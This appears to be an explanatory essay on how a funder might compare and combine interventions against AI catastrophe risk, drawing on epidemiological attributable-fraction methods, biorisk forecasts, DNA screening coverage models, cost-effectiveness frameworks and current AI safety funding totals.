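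Suppose 60% of a population do not smoke, 20% smoke lightly and have twice the non-smokers' risk of some disease, and 20% smoke heavily and have four times the risk. The average relative risk is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8. If nobody smoked, it would be 1, so the attributable fraction is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. Turning half of the heavy smokers into light smokers would lower the average to 1.6 and prevent 11% of cases. Persuading half of the light smokers to quit would lower it to 1.7 and prevent 6%. Each programme changes the habits of 10% of the population, but the first prevents twice as many cases, even though nobody quits smoking.

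Racing between AI developers also comes in degrees. Persuading the most reckless developer to take moderate care might reduce risk more than persuading a fairly careful one to stop racing entirely. The funder cannot use the removal effect for racing as a whole to choose between these interventions, because it is an estimate for a world where all racing has stopped.

### Risk that is already too late to avoid

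The attributable fraction measures the effect of past exposure, but a funder can affect only the future. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study, uses a framework by the health researchers Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez that distinguishes attributable from avoidable burden. Attributable burden is how much less disease there could be now if people's past exposure had been different. Avoidable burden is how much future disease could be reduced by changing exposure now.

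Avoidable burden can be considerably smaller than attributable burden. *Beyond Attributable Burden* (Kuhn, Rothman and colleagues, 2016) discusses this for household air pollution, which clean cookstoves can reduce. If people are already switching to modern stoves, some of the disease will disappear without a new programme. If smoke does its damage slowly, people who breathed it for years will still fall ill after they get a clean stove.

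According to *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019*, avoidable burden is "arguably more relevant to policy prioritisation", but most work has estimated attributable burden. The paper gives two reasons: estimating avoidable burden requires detailed scenarios of future health, and the two measures are likely to be highly correlated.

Neither reason applies well to AI catastrophe. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a risk share is itself a forecast and saves the funder little guesswork. The correlation may also be weak. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model after a new law takes effect. Suppose 1 of the 4 points of misuse risk comes from models that people have already downloaded. The identity law could then avoid at most 3 points, even though this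 assumption doesn't change misuse's share of the risk.

Murray and Lopez also distinguished several levels to which exposure might fall, summarised in *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*. The theoretical minimum is the level with the lowest possible risk, whether or not anyone can reach it. The plausible minimum is one we can imagine reaching. The feasible minimum is one that some population has already reached, and the cost-effective minimum is what a set of cost-effective measures would achieve. The removal effect uses the theoretical minimum. For AI, a feasible minimum might be the risk that would remain if every developer were as careful as the most careful one is now. This still does not specify a programme, but it gives the funder a more realistic idea of the possible gain.

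### The same reduction by different means

Even an estimate of partial, future change can mislead if it doesn't specify how the change would come about. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) addressed this problem during a dispute over how many US deaths obesity causes. Researchers were trying to settle the dispute with better data and statistical methods. Levine argued that these could not show what reducing obesity would achieve, because the effect depends on how people lose the weight.

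Obesity could become much rarer because people were persuaded to eat better and exercise more, because they had liposuction or gene therapy, or because of a disaster, and each would affect deaths very differently. None would necessarily reduce deaths by the attributable fraction, which assumes that the excess risk disappears and nothing else changes. Levine therefore asks which available intervention could remove the excess risk without changing anything else.

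Her most extreme example is breast cancer. If a researcher counted being over 15 as a risk factor, the attributable fraction would be 100%, but no public health programme could use that figure.

The same problem arises if we ask what would happen "without misalignment". Misalignment might disappear because researchers learn to give AI systems the intended goals, or because governments stop anyone from building advanced AI, which would also reduce misuse and racing. The removal effect of 10 points applies only to the first case, and only if better alignment does not make AI more useful to attackers, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear it might.

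People could easily make this mistake with the forecasts in a recent survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100. The median estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly. The median expert attributed about 67% of all global catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid case and about 30% in the slow one.

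The survey's 8-percentage-point difference doesn't show how much slowing AI down would change the risk. Progress might be slow because current methods stop working, because governments agree on limits, or because a war destroys chip factories. The risk would differ in each case, and we can't tell from the survey which of them the experts had in mind for the slow scenario. A funder considering a campaign for an international agreement therefore needs a forecast for that agreement.

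Levine says that calling the attributable fraction the part of the disease we could eliminate is meaningless if nobody can name a suitable intervention. This seems a little too strong for setting priorities, because the removal effect still limits what a programme can achieve by acting on only one cause. If a cause has a removal effect of only 0.1 points, a funder doesn't need to study a proposal in detail to reject its claim that reducing that cause would save a whole point. Levine wants epidemiologists to explain what policymakers should do with the fraction, not to stop calculating it.

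### Programmes A, B and C

The funder can compare three programmes in the three-cause model. Programme A is a grant for alignment research, Programme B is the identity law, and Programme C is an agreement between developers to test their systems for longer before release, which makes racing a little less dangerous.

| Programme | Risk it acts on | Part it removes | Effect | Total risk afterwards |
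|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, alignment research | 10 points that need misalignment | 3% | 0.3 points | 13.7% |
| B, identity law | 4 points that need misuse | 40% | 1.6 points | 12.4% |
| C, testing agreement | 8 points that racing adds | 10% | 0.8 points | 13.2% |

Misalignment has the largest share of the risk, followed by racing and then misuse, but ranking the three by the effect of their programmes reverses the order. The order may change again once the funder accounts for costs. If the funder pays for more than one programme, the combined effect is not simply the sum of the separate effects.

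Ranking the causes by removal effect would not have helped here, because it gives the same order as ranking them by share. Misalignment has 2.5 times the removal effect of misuse, so A would have a larger effect than B only if it removed more than 0.4 times the percentage that B removes. B removes 40%, so A would have to remove 16% to match it, and 8% to match C.

Break-even figures like these are useful because the funder may not trust the 3%. Someone who works on alignment might argue that the grant would remove 5% or even 10%, and nobody could prove them wrong. B would still have the larger effect at either figure, so the funder can choose between A and B without settling that argument. The choice between A and C does depend on it, since A beats C at 10% but not at 5%.

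An average effect of 3% could come from a 90% chance that the research achieves nothing and a 10% chance that it removes 30% of the misalignment risk. For the average to reach 16%, the chance of such a breakthrough would have to be 53%. A funder who thinks a breakthrough is that likely should be able to say what the researchers will try, why it is likely to work, and why developers would use the results.

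The funder should also apply each percentage to the right quantity. Multiplying by Shapley values would give 0.21 points for A, 1.2 for B and 0.4 for C. The order happens to be right, but C's estimate is only half its true effect, because racing's Shapley value is half its removal effect.

### Forecasts for a human-caused epidemic

Estimates like these exist for a few real measures. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, along with 22 top generalist forecasters, about the annual risk in 2028 of an epidemic that people cause and that kills more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports these median answers from the experts:

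| Situation | Annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study, describes the measures in more detail. The model safeguards include a requirement to keep the weights of the most capable models private and protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. Under the screening measure, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders for anything suspicious.

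In the influenza scenario, AI raises the annual risk by 0.95 percentage points, which is 76% of the new total of 1.25%. The two measures together remove 0.85 percentage points, or 68% of the total, and one of them, screening, doesn't change AI. Screening can still prevent an attack that AI made possible, because an attacker who gets good advice from a model also needs materials. AI's large share of the risk therefore doesn't show that the money should go to making AI models safer. Screening may also stop some attackers who never used AI, so the remaining 0.4% need not consist of the original 0.3% plus 0.1% due to AI.

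The 0.85 is the joint effect of screening and model safeguards. Nearly all of it could come from either measure, or each could have little effect without the other. A funder who can support only one of them needs a forecast of what each would do on its own.

There are other reasons to treat the figure with caution. It is the difference between two medians, and the median of the individual experts' differences could be larger or smaller. The forecast of risk if governments require screening may also reflect more than the effect of the requirement, because governments that impose it may be taking biosecurity more seriously in other ways or may have had a recent scare.

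The forecast also applies only if both measures are adopted. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI reaches the influenza scenario, and a campaign would raise the chance of both measures being adopted by 10 percentage points. Counting only that scenario, the campaign would lower the annual risk by an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.85, or about 0.04 percentage points, though it might also reduce risk in other scenarios. This is a twentieth of the forecast effect, but it could still be worth a lot if the campaign is cheap.

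### How new evidence changes the estimate

The institute later tested some of these judgements against an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete three core tasks, against 12% of those without it. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

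Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 made no change, and 9 raised theirs. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, their median estimate was 0.7%.

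These figures are not strictly comparable with the 2025 study, because the forecasters were different and the definition of an outbreak also included those causing $1 trillion in damage. But they give an idea of how much the effect of the two measures depends on how high the risk would be without them. If AI raised the annual risk to 0.7% instead of 1.25%, and the measures still brought it down to 0.4%, they would remove 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.85.

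It is hard to say whether the experts tend to overestimate or underestimate AI. They expected too much of it in the laboratory, and the virologists' forecasts were less accurate than those of the generalist forecasters. But most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the top team on the virology test until after 2030, and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The trial's results are also out of date, since the models it used are well behind today's.

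Forecasts for particular policies may soon become easier to get. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of various catastrophes, and an accompanying white paper includes preliminary forecasts conditional on policies. Fatigue doesn't limit how many questions AI models can answer, so a funder could get forecasts for each measure alone, both together and neither. These would still need checking, because in September 2026 the four models' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

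### Adoption, coverage and displacement in DNA screening

DNA screening is far enough along for a funder to estimate some of the factors separately. One is the chance of adoption, which has risen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes support from both US parties and from the industry, and similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, but also warns of gridlock in Congress. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from a US think tank, says that governments had not put mandates into effect by June. Wide support makes a law more likely to pass even without another advocacy grant, so the next grant may add less than an earlier one would have.

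IFP's guide sets a coverage target of more than 80% of suppliers. It counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that sell gene-length DNA, of which 25% are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the European Union. Laws in the United States and the European Union would cover 36% of suppliers, and adding China would raise this to 69%. To reach the target, some companies elsewhere would have to screen voluntarily. National rules can also affect suppliers abroad. At least one German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

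Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, wrote the guide, so they have an interest in screening's success. But they acknowledge that it achieves little at low coverage. In a model they developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, raising coverage from 10% to 20% makes hardly any difference, because attackers still have a good chance of finding a supplier that does not screen. The benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50–60%.

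A simpler model shows why. Suppose an attacker chooses a supplier at random, and let x be the chance that the supplier screens and blocks the order. After a blocked order, there is a chance r that the attacker gives up or the police step in. Otherwise the attacker tries again with another supplier chosen at random. The fraction of attackers that screening stops for good is

rx / (1 − x + rx)

If r is 1, every blocked attacker is stopped for good and the fraction is simply x. If r is 0, the fraction is zero for any x below 1, because blocked attackers keep trying until someone fills the order. The table uses r = 0.5 and assumes that suppliers who screen block 90% of dangerous orders.

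| Suppliers that screen | Attackers blocked at the first attempt | Attackers stopped for good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 29% |
| 80% | 72% | 56% |
| 100% | 90% | 82% |

The gap between the last two columns is due to displacement. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers stops another 5% of attackers, while raising it from 80% to 100% stops another 26%, an average of 13% for each additional tenth of suppliers. A funder who extrapolated from the effect of the first few companies that screen would greatly underestimate what a law covering nearly all suppliers could do.

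The calculation assumes that attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen. If they could, they would all go to one that does not, and screening would stop nobody until every supplier did it. IFP's guide therefore advises against publishing a list of the companies that screen, even though such a list would reward responsible companies. It compares DNA screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid.

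Displacement is just as important for safeguards on AI models. The experts who forecast a risk of 0.4% assumed that all the most capable models would have private weights and protection against jailbreaks. A programme that improved only one developer's safeguards would leave attackers free to use another developer's model, so the funder should expect it to achieve much less than the model safeguards' part of the 0.85 percentage points.

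## Add costs and what is already being spent

The identity law (Programme B) has the largest effect of the funder's three programmes, but it may also be the most expensive. Suppose the alignment grant costs $10M, the campaign for the identity law $80M, and the testing agreement $20M. These costs, like the effects, are invented.

| Programme | Effect | Cost | Points removed per $10M |
|---|---|---|---|
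| A, alignment research | 0.3 points | $10M | 0.3 |
| B, identity law | 1.6 points | $80M | 0.2 |
| C, testing agreement | 0.8 points | $20M | 0.4 |

Ranking the programmes by the share of catastrophe risk from the cause each one targets gives the order A, C, B. Ranking them by effect gives B, C, A, and ranking them by effect per dollar gives C, A, B.

C's lead over A is small. A would match C if the research removed 4% of the misalignment risk instead of 3%, so the funder now has to settle the disagreement about that number. B would match C if the campaign cost $40M. If the law already had a 60% chance of passing, $10M spent on the campaign would remove less than 0.08 points.

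Which costs to count depends on who is choosing. A philanthropist with a fixed budget would count the $20M spent on arranging the testing agreement. A government should also count what developers and their customers lose when products come out later, which could be far more than $20M. Staff time can also be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that staff time is the main limit on its impact. A funder whose staff can investigate only one more proposal this year might reasonably pick B, because it removes the most risk per proposal.

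### Size, tractability and neglectedness

Often nobody has estimated the effect of a particular programme, and the funder has to compare whole problems. The usual method splits the risk removed per extra dollar into three factors:

risk removed / extra $ = (size of the problem) × (% of the problem removed / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra $)

The percentages cancel, leaving risk removed per dollar. The second factor is tractability. The third is neglectedness, which is just one divided by current resources, since an extra $1M is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10M and a 0.1% increase for one that spends $1B. So

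risk removed per dollar = size × tractability / current resources

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out this version, with "scale" for size and "solvability" for tractability. 80,000 Hours credits Coefficient Giving with the original framework.

A risk share is at best an estimate of the first factor. Suppose misalignment has 10 points of removable risk and receives $500M a year, while misuse has 4 points and receives $50M. Suppose also that 1% more money would remove 0.1% of the removable risk from either problem. For misalignment, 1% more is $5M, which removes 0.01 points, or 0.002 points per $1M. For misuse, 1% more is $0.5M, which removes 0.004 points, or 0.008 points per $1M. An extra dollar spent on misalignment therefore removes a quarter as much risk as one spent on misuse, because misalignment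 has 2.5 times the removable risk but ten times the spending.

Even a factor of four may be too small to act on. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times the effect per dollar. It treats a difference of three points or less, which is a factor of up to about 30, as a close call. Having 2.5 times the removable risk adds only 0.8 points.

### Criticisms of the formula

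The formula may be unnecessary, since anyone who can estimate all three factors could instead estimate directly how much an extra dollar would achieve. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* proposes a simpler version with two factors, the size of the problem and the percentage of it that an extra dollar would solve. Current spending then matters only because that percentage usually falls as spending rises. The three factors may still be easier to judge separately. Few people know what fraction of AI risk $1,000 would remove, but a researcher may have a view on what the field could do with twice its budget, and some surveys ask experts to rate tractability.

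The formula can also be used to check a direct estimate. Programme A is supposed to remove 3% of misalignment risk for $10M. If the field already spends $500M, that is a 2% increase in resources. Doubling a budget takes about 35 successive increases of 2%, and if each removed another 3%, doubling the budget would remove more than 100% of the risk. If doubling it would instead remove 10%, a typical $10M would remove about 0.03 points, a tenth of the estimate for A, and A would rank below B.

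B's estimate is more plausible on the same test. Its $80M would raise spending on misuse from $50M to $130M, about 1.4 doublings. It is supposed to remove 40% of the risk, or 29% per doubling, which is optimistic but possible. The funder should therefore ask why A would be ten times as good as ordinary alignment work. There might be a good reason, such as a new method that nobody has had the money to test, and the example will assume there is one and keep the 3%.

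A second criticism is that the result depends on where one draws the boundaries of a problem. Somebody could take all 10 points of misalignment risk as the size and divide by the $5M spent worldwide on one promising technique. This would make the technique look 100 times as neglected as alignment research as a whole, even if it could address only a small part of the risk. *ITN 201*, a guide to pitfalls in such estimates, recommends using the same boundaries for every factor. That removes the inconsistency, but a well-chosen narrow problem still tends to score higher than a broad one, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. For example, "malaria" looks better than "global health" because malaria is an unusually good part of global health to work on.

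Spending is also hard to count because much of the progress on a problem may come from people working on something else. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where general biomedical research probably contributes more than the small field that studies ageing. AI companies similarly have commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions. 80,000 Hours suggests counting only direct effort and giving the problem a lower tractability score, because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. A funder who lowers tractability and also counts the companies' work in current resources would penalise alignment twice.

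Low spending can also be a sign that a problem is hopeless, as with teleportation. But some people argue that tractability usually varies much less than size or spending. Suppose that doubling the resources for an ordinary problem solves 10% of it. If every doubling achieves the same amount, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times its current resources, to reach 10%. Few problems that people seriously consider are that hard. The argument is reasonable for established fields, but weaker for an AI problem that nobody yet knows how to approach.

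Finally, the formula fits best when returns diminish steadily, which they don't always do. DNA screening, for example, achieves little until more than half of suppliers take part. A field with no money may therefore be a worse place for the next grant than one halfway to its goal. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) handles such cases by replacing neglectedness with "leverage", the effect of the next unit of work divided by the average effect of the work so far. The student revising for exams had a leverage of one quarter in mathematics, because the next unit of work would add half a mark and earlier units had added two on average. For DNA screening at low coverage, leverage would be greater than one.

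### Why returns might be logarithmic

80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish in most fields because people take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, gives an argument for how fast they diminish in fields that contain many different problems, such as a branch of research or lobbying for a range of policies.

Suppose a field has ten problems that would cost about $1M each to solve, ten that would cost $10M each, and ten that would cost $100M each, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average. Solving the first ten costs $10M, the next ten $100M, and the last ten $1B. Each batch costs ten times as much as the one before but produces about the same benefit. Returns are therefore roughly logarithmic, meaning that total benefit rises by about the same amount each time spending is multiplied by ten. An extra dollar then achieves half as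 much when the field has twice the money.

The argument assumes that difficulty varies widely and is mostly unrelated to benefit, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. The result also depends on how people choose problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Researchers can't tell which are easy, so they work on all of them at once. Raising total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 then cuts the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

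Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, finds support for the pattern in data from several fields, including drug approvals and past research progress. But the approximation can fail when a field is just starting or nearly finished, so it may not hold for the newer parts of AI safety. It also fits alignment research better than it fits a campaign to pass a single law.

### When spending in proportion to share is best

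If returns are logarithmic, there is a case in which the shares are exactly the right way to divide a budget. Let sᵢ be the share of cause i and xᵢ the total spending on it, and suppose that this spending reduces risk by

k × sᵢ × ln(xᵢ)

with the same k for every cause. An extra dollar spent on cause i then reduces risk by k × sᵢ / xᵢ, which is size times tractability divided by current resources again, with k as the tractability.

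At the best split, an extra dollar must reduce risk by the same amount whichever cause it goes to, since otherwise the funder could reduce risk further by moving a dollar from one cause to another. So sᵢ / xᵢ must be the same for every cause, which means spending must be proportional to share. With the adviser's shares of 50%, 29% and 21%, the best split of $100M is $50M for misalignment, $29M for racing and $21M for misuse.

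*Is AI safety still neglected?* applies the same rule to larger categories. If AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risk and returns are logarithmic, it should get ten times the resources. The rule also supports Toby Ord's advice to spend in proportion to the size of each risk when we have no idea which is more tractable. The funder's average guess of k only has to be the same for each cause, even if the true values differ, because the expected reduction in risk depends only on that average.

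The result describes how all the money should be divided, including other funders' money, so the funder could easily misapply it to its own grant alone. Suppose other funders have already committed $45M to misalignment, $5M to racing and $10M to misuse, and our funder has $40M to add. To reach the best division of the combined $100M, the funder should give $24M to racing, $11M to misuse and only $5M to misalignment, even though misalignment has half of the risk.

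If tractability (k) also differs between causes, spending should be proportional to k times each cause's share of the risk. For example, if money works three times as well against misuse as against the other two causes, misuse should get 44% of the spending, misalignment 35% and racing 20%, even though misuse has the smallest share of the risk.

A Shapley share isn't quite the right measure of size here, either. In the three-cause model, cutting a cause by 1% lowers the total by 1% of that cause's removal effect. That is a drop of 0.10 points for misalignment, 0.08 for racing and 0.04 for misuse. So if tractability is the percentage cut in the cause itself, the best division while the cuts are small is about 45% for misalignment, 36% for racing and 18% for misuse. Shapley shares would give racing only 29%.

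### When it is not

Returns may diminish in a different way. Suppose each extra $1M removes about 2% of whatever risk remains from a cause. After xᵢ million dollars, a cause that started with a risk of rᵢ has

rᵢ × e^(−0.02 × xᵢ)

left. Take two causes with risks of 80 and 20 units, so that their shares are 80% and 20%. At first a dollar does four times as much good against the larger cause, and the funder should spend only on that one until it has also fallen to 20 units. This takes ln(80/20) / 0.02, or about $69M. From then on the causes are equally large, and the funder should split every further dollar evenly between them.

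| Budget | Best split | Risk left with the best split | Risk left with an 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50M | 100/0 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| $100M | 85/15 | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| $400M | 59/41 | 1.5 | 4.2 |

The shares are the same in every row, but as the budget grows, the best split moves from giving everything to the larger cause towards giving each cause half. Proportional spending, which is 80/20 here, is best only at a budget of about $116M. It gives the smaller cause too much at smaller budgets and too little at larger ones.

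How much this matters also depends on the budget. At $100M, following the shares leaves only 0.2 units more risk than the best split, so a year of research into the shape of the curve would not be worth paying for. At $400M, following the shares leaves nearly three times as much risk as the best split.

### What funders spend now

Coefficient Giving has published totals for AI and biosecurity. The 2026 figure for biosecurity runs only to September.

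| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | On track for over $1B |
| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | Over $150M so far |

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders and was last updated on 1 November. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information. Its total for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher because it includes more of the organisation's funds.

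| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders together | $32M | $138M |

These add up to about $570M for 2025 and $1.85B for 2026, but some money is counted twice because some funders give through others. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is among the least certain because the foundation has not published a list of the grants, and its programme also covers the effects of AI on young people. The totals leave out most of what governments and AI companies spend.

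Neither source divides the money between misalignment, misuse and racing. Funders tend to report by field or type of work. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of that year's grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund under AI and 7% under biosecurity. Our funder would have to sort grants one at a time, and many would fit more than one category. Securing AI models against theft could reduce misuse, and might also reduce racing if it keeps rivals from catching up. Biosecurity grants help protect against natural pandemics as well as attackers who use AI.

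Neglectedness estimates also go out of date quickly because funding is growing so fast. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, tripling a field's budget cuts what the next dollar achieves to a third. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* suggests that AI risk might have been the best cause to fund in 2013 and then become a lower priority after OpenAI brought in more money, so a claim that one cause is the top priority needs a date. A single grant can noticeably change total funding. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160M for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That is more than a quarter of what Manifund's 13 funders gave to all of AI safety in 2025.

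Alignment may still be a good use of money, because a crowded field can offer more per dollar than an empty one if its problem is large or tractable enough. Faster AI progress may also have created useful projects that did not exist two years ago, and Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them. But an adviser who used 2024 spending to argue that alignment is neglected should redo the calculation with current figures.

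### How much to spend in total

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, addresses the size of the whole budget. In this economic model, people choose how much of their income to consume and how much to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of several years. They should keep spending until the last dollar would do them as much good if they consumed it. This gives

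s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the fraction of income that goes to reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life relative to a year's consumption. The remaining factor, η, is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, which is tractability under another name.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times annual consumption per person. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. So it could be worth spending nearly 2% of national income even if people don't care about future generations.

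In the full model, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk, and that this part falls exponentially as spending rises, as in the 80 and 20 example. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, the period lasts ten years, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year. Doubling the risk to 2% raises this to 23.2%, well short of double.

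The answer depends heavily on how well the money works. The following figures keep everything else at the baseline.

| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | Best spending per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP |

If spending is ineffective enough, people should consume their income instead. But the best budget is also smaller at 80% effectiveness than at 50%, because less money is enough to remove most of the risk that spending can remove. If spending could only ever remove 20% of the total risk instead of half, the best budget falls from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9%.

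Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, but it was zero in 33.1% of them. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly 170 times the 2026 total for Manifund's 13 funders.

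The case for spending more is strong if one accepts the model's middle values, but Jones had no record of past spending on which to base the ranges for effectiveness. Nobody has seen what spending even 1% of GDP would do to AI risk. By Jones's approximation, if the risk is 1%, the first dollar spent buys about $3 worth of safety in the baseline case, but only about 60 cents' worth if spending is a fifth as effective. The model also treats AI risk as a single danger, so it can't be used to decide how to divide the money among causes.

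## Choose a combination of interventions

Suppose the funder now has $100M to spend on the three programmes. An obvious method is to fund them in order of points removed per dollar until the money runs out. The funder buys C for $20M and then A for $10M. B is next, but it costs $80M and only $70M is left. A and C together remove 1.08 points, and the remaining $70M is unspent.

Programmes B and C together would use the whole $100M and remove 2.32 points, more than twice as much. Three programmes give only seven combinations, so the funder can check them all.

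| Programmes | Cost | Sum of separate effects | Effect together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10M | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | $20M | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A and C | $30M | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| B | $80M | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| A and B | $90M | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| B and C | $100M | 2.40 | 2.32 |
| A, B and C | $110M | 2.70 | 2.60 |

The ranking fails here because B has to be funded in full, at $80M, since half a campaign for a law may achieve nothing. How much this matters depends on what else the funder could do with the $70M left after funding A and C. If it could spend that money on other projects that remove 0.18 points per $10M, it would do as well as if it had funded B and C. A funder that makes hundreds of small grants loses little by working down a list, because the amount left at the end is small, but one choosing between a few large programmes can lose a lot.

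With $10M above its budget, the funder could buy all three programmes and remove a further 0.28 points, which is better value than B.

### Programmes that overlap

B alone removes 1.6 points of risk and C alone removes 0.8, but together they remove 2.32 instead of 2.40. The 0.08 difference comes from the 2 points that need both misuse and racing. C alone removes 10% of those points, or 0.2, but if B, the identity law, has already cut them to 1.2, C removes only 0.12. A and C overlap in the same way in the 6 points that need both misalignment and racing, but by less than 0.02, because A removes so little. A and B don't overlap, because no part of the risk needs both misalignment and misuse.

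If one programme removes a fraction e of a joint piece of risk and another removes a fraction f of it, the overlap is e × f × the size of the piece. The overlap is therefore small when both programmes are weak and large when both are strong. Suppose one programme removed 80% of the risk that needs misalignment and another removed 80% of the risk that racing adds. Their separate effects would be 8 and 6.4 points. These add up to 14.4 points, which is more than the total risk, but together the programmes would remove 10.56 points.

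When a danger has to get past several layers of protection, a reasonable default is to multiply together the fractions of the risk that remain after each intervention. The encyclopedia entry *Defense in depth* explains that halving the chance of getting past any one layer halves the total risk, whatever that chance was. Two programmes that each halve the chance of getting past a different layer therefore leave a quarter of the risk.

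But this assumes that the programmes stop cases independently of each other, which may not be true. Suppose two programmes against misuse would each stop 40% of attackers. Together they would stop 64% if they work independently, 80% if they stop entirely different people, and only 40% if they stop the same ones. An identity check and a system that flags suspicious requests might both catch mostly careless attackers and miss the skilled ones. The funder should ask the people proposing each programme which attackers it would miss.

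### Programmes that need each other

Some pairs of programmes achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example of two reckless developers, stopping one removes no risk and stopping both removes 12 points. Suppose a campaign to stop either developer costs $40M and has an independent 50% chance of success. Either campaign alone would remove no risk, but together they have a 25% chance of stopping both developers, so they remove 3 points on average for $80M, nearly twice what B removes for the same price. A funder who ranked programmes individually would put both campaigns last and never fund them.

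A funder can tell whether two interventions overlap or depend on each other by asking what other route a threat could take if one intervention blocked it. DNA screening and safeguards on AI models overlap, because either can stop the same attack. Safeguards on two rival models depend on each other, because an attacker refused by one model can turn to the other.

Two programmes can also work better together when one limits the other's side effects. Suppose that better alignment helps attackers, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear, and that the alignment grant raises misuse risk by 5%, or 0.2 points. On its own, the grant then lowers total risk by only 0.1 points instead of 0.3. With the identity law in place, misuse risk is already lower, so the same 5% increase adds only 0.12 points and the grant lowers total risk by 0.18 points.

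### Safeguards that fail together

Uncertainty about whether a programme will work is another reason to evaluate interventions as a set. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which would prevent a disaster. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

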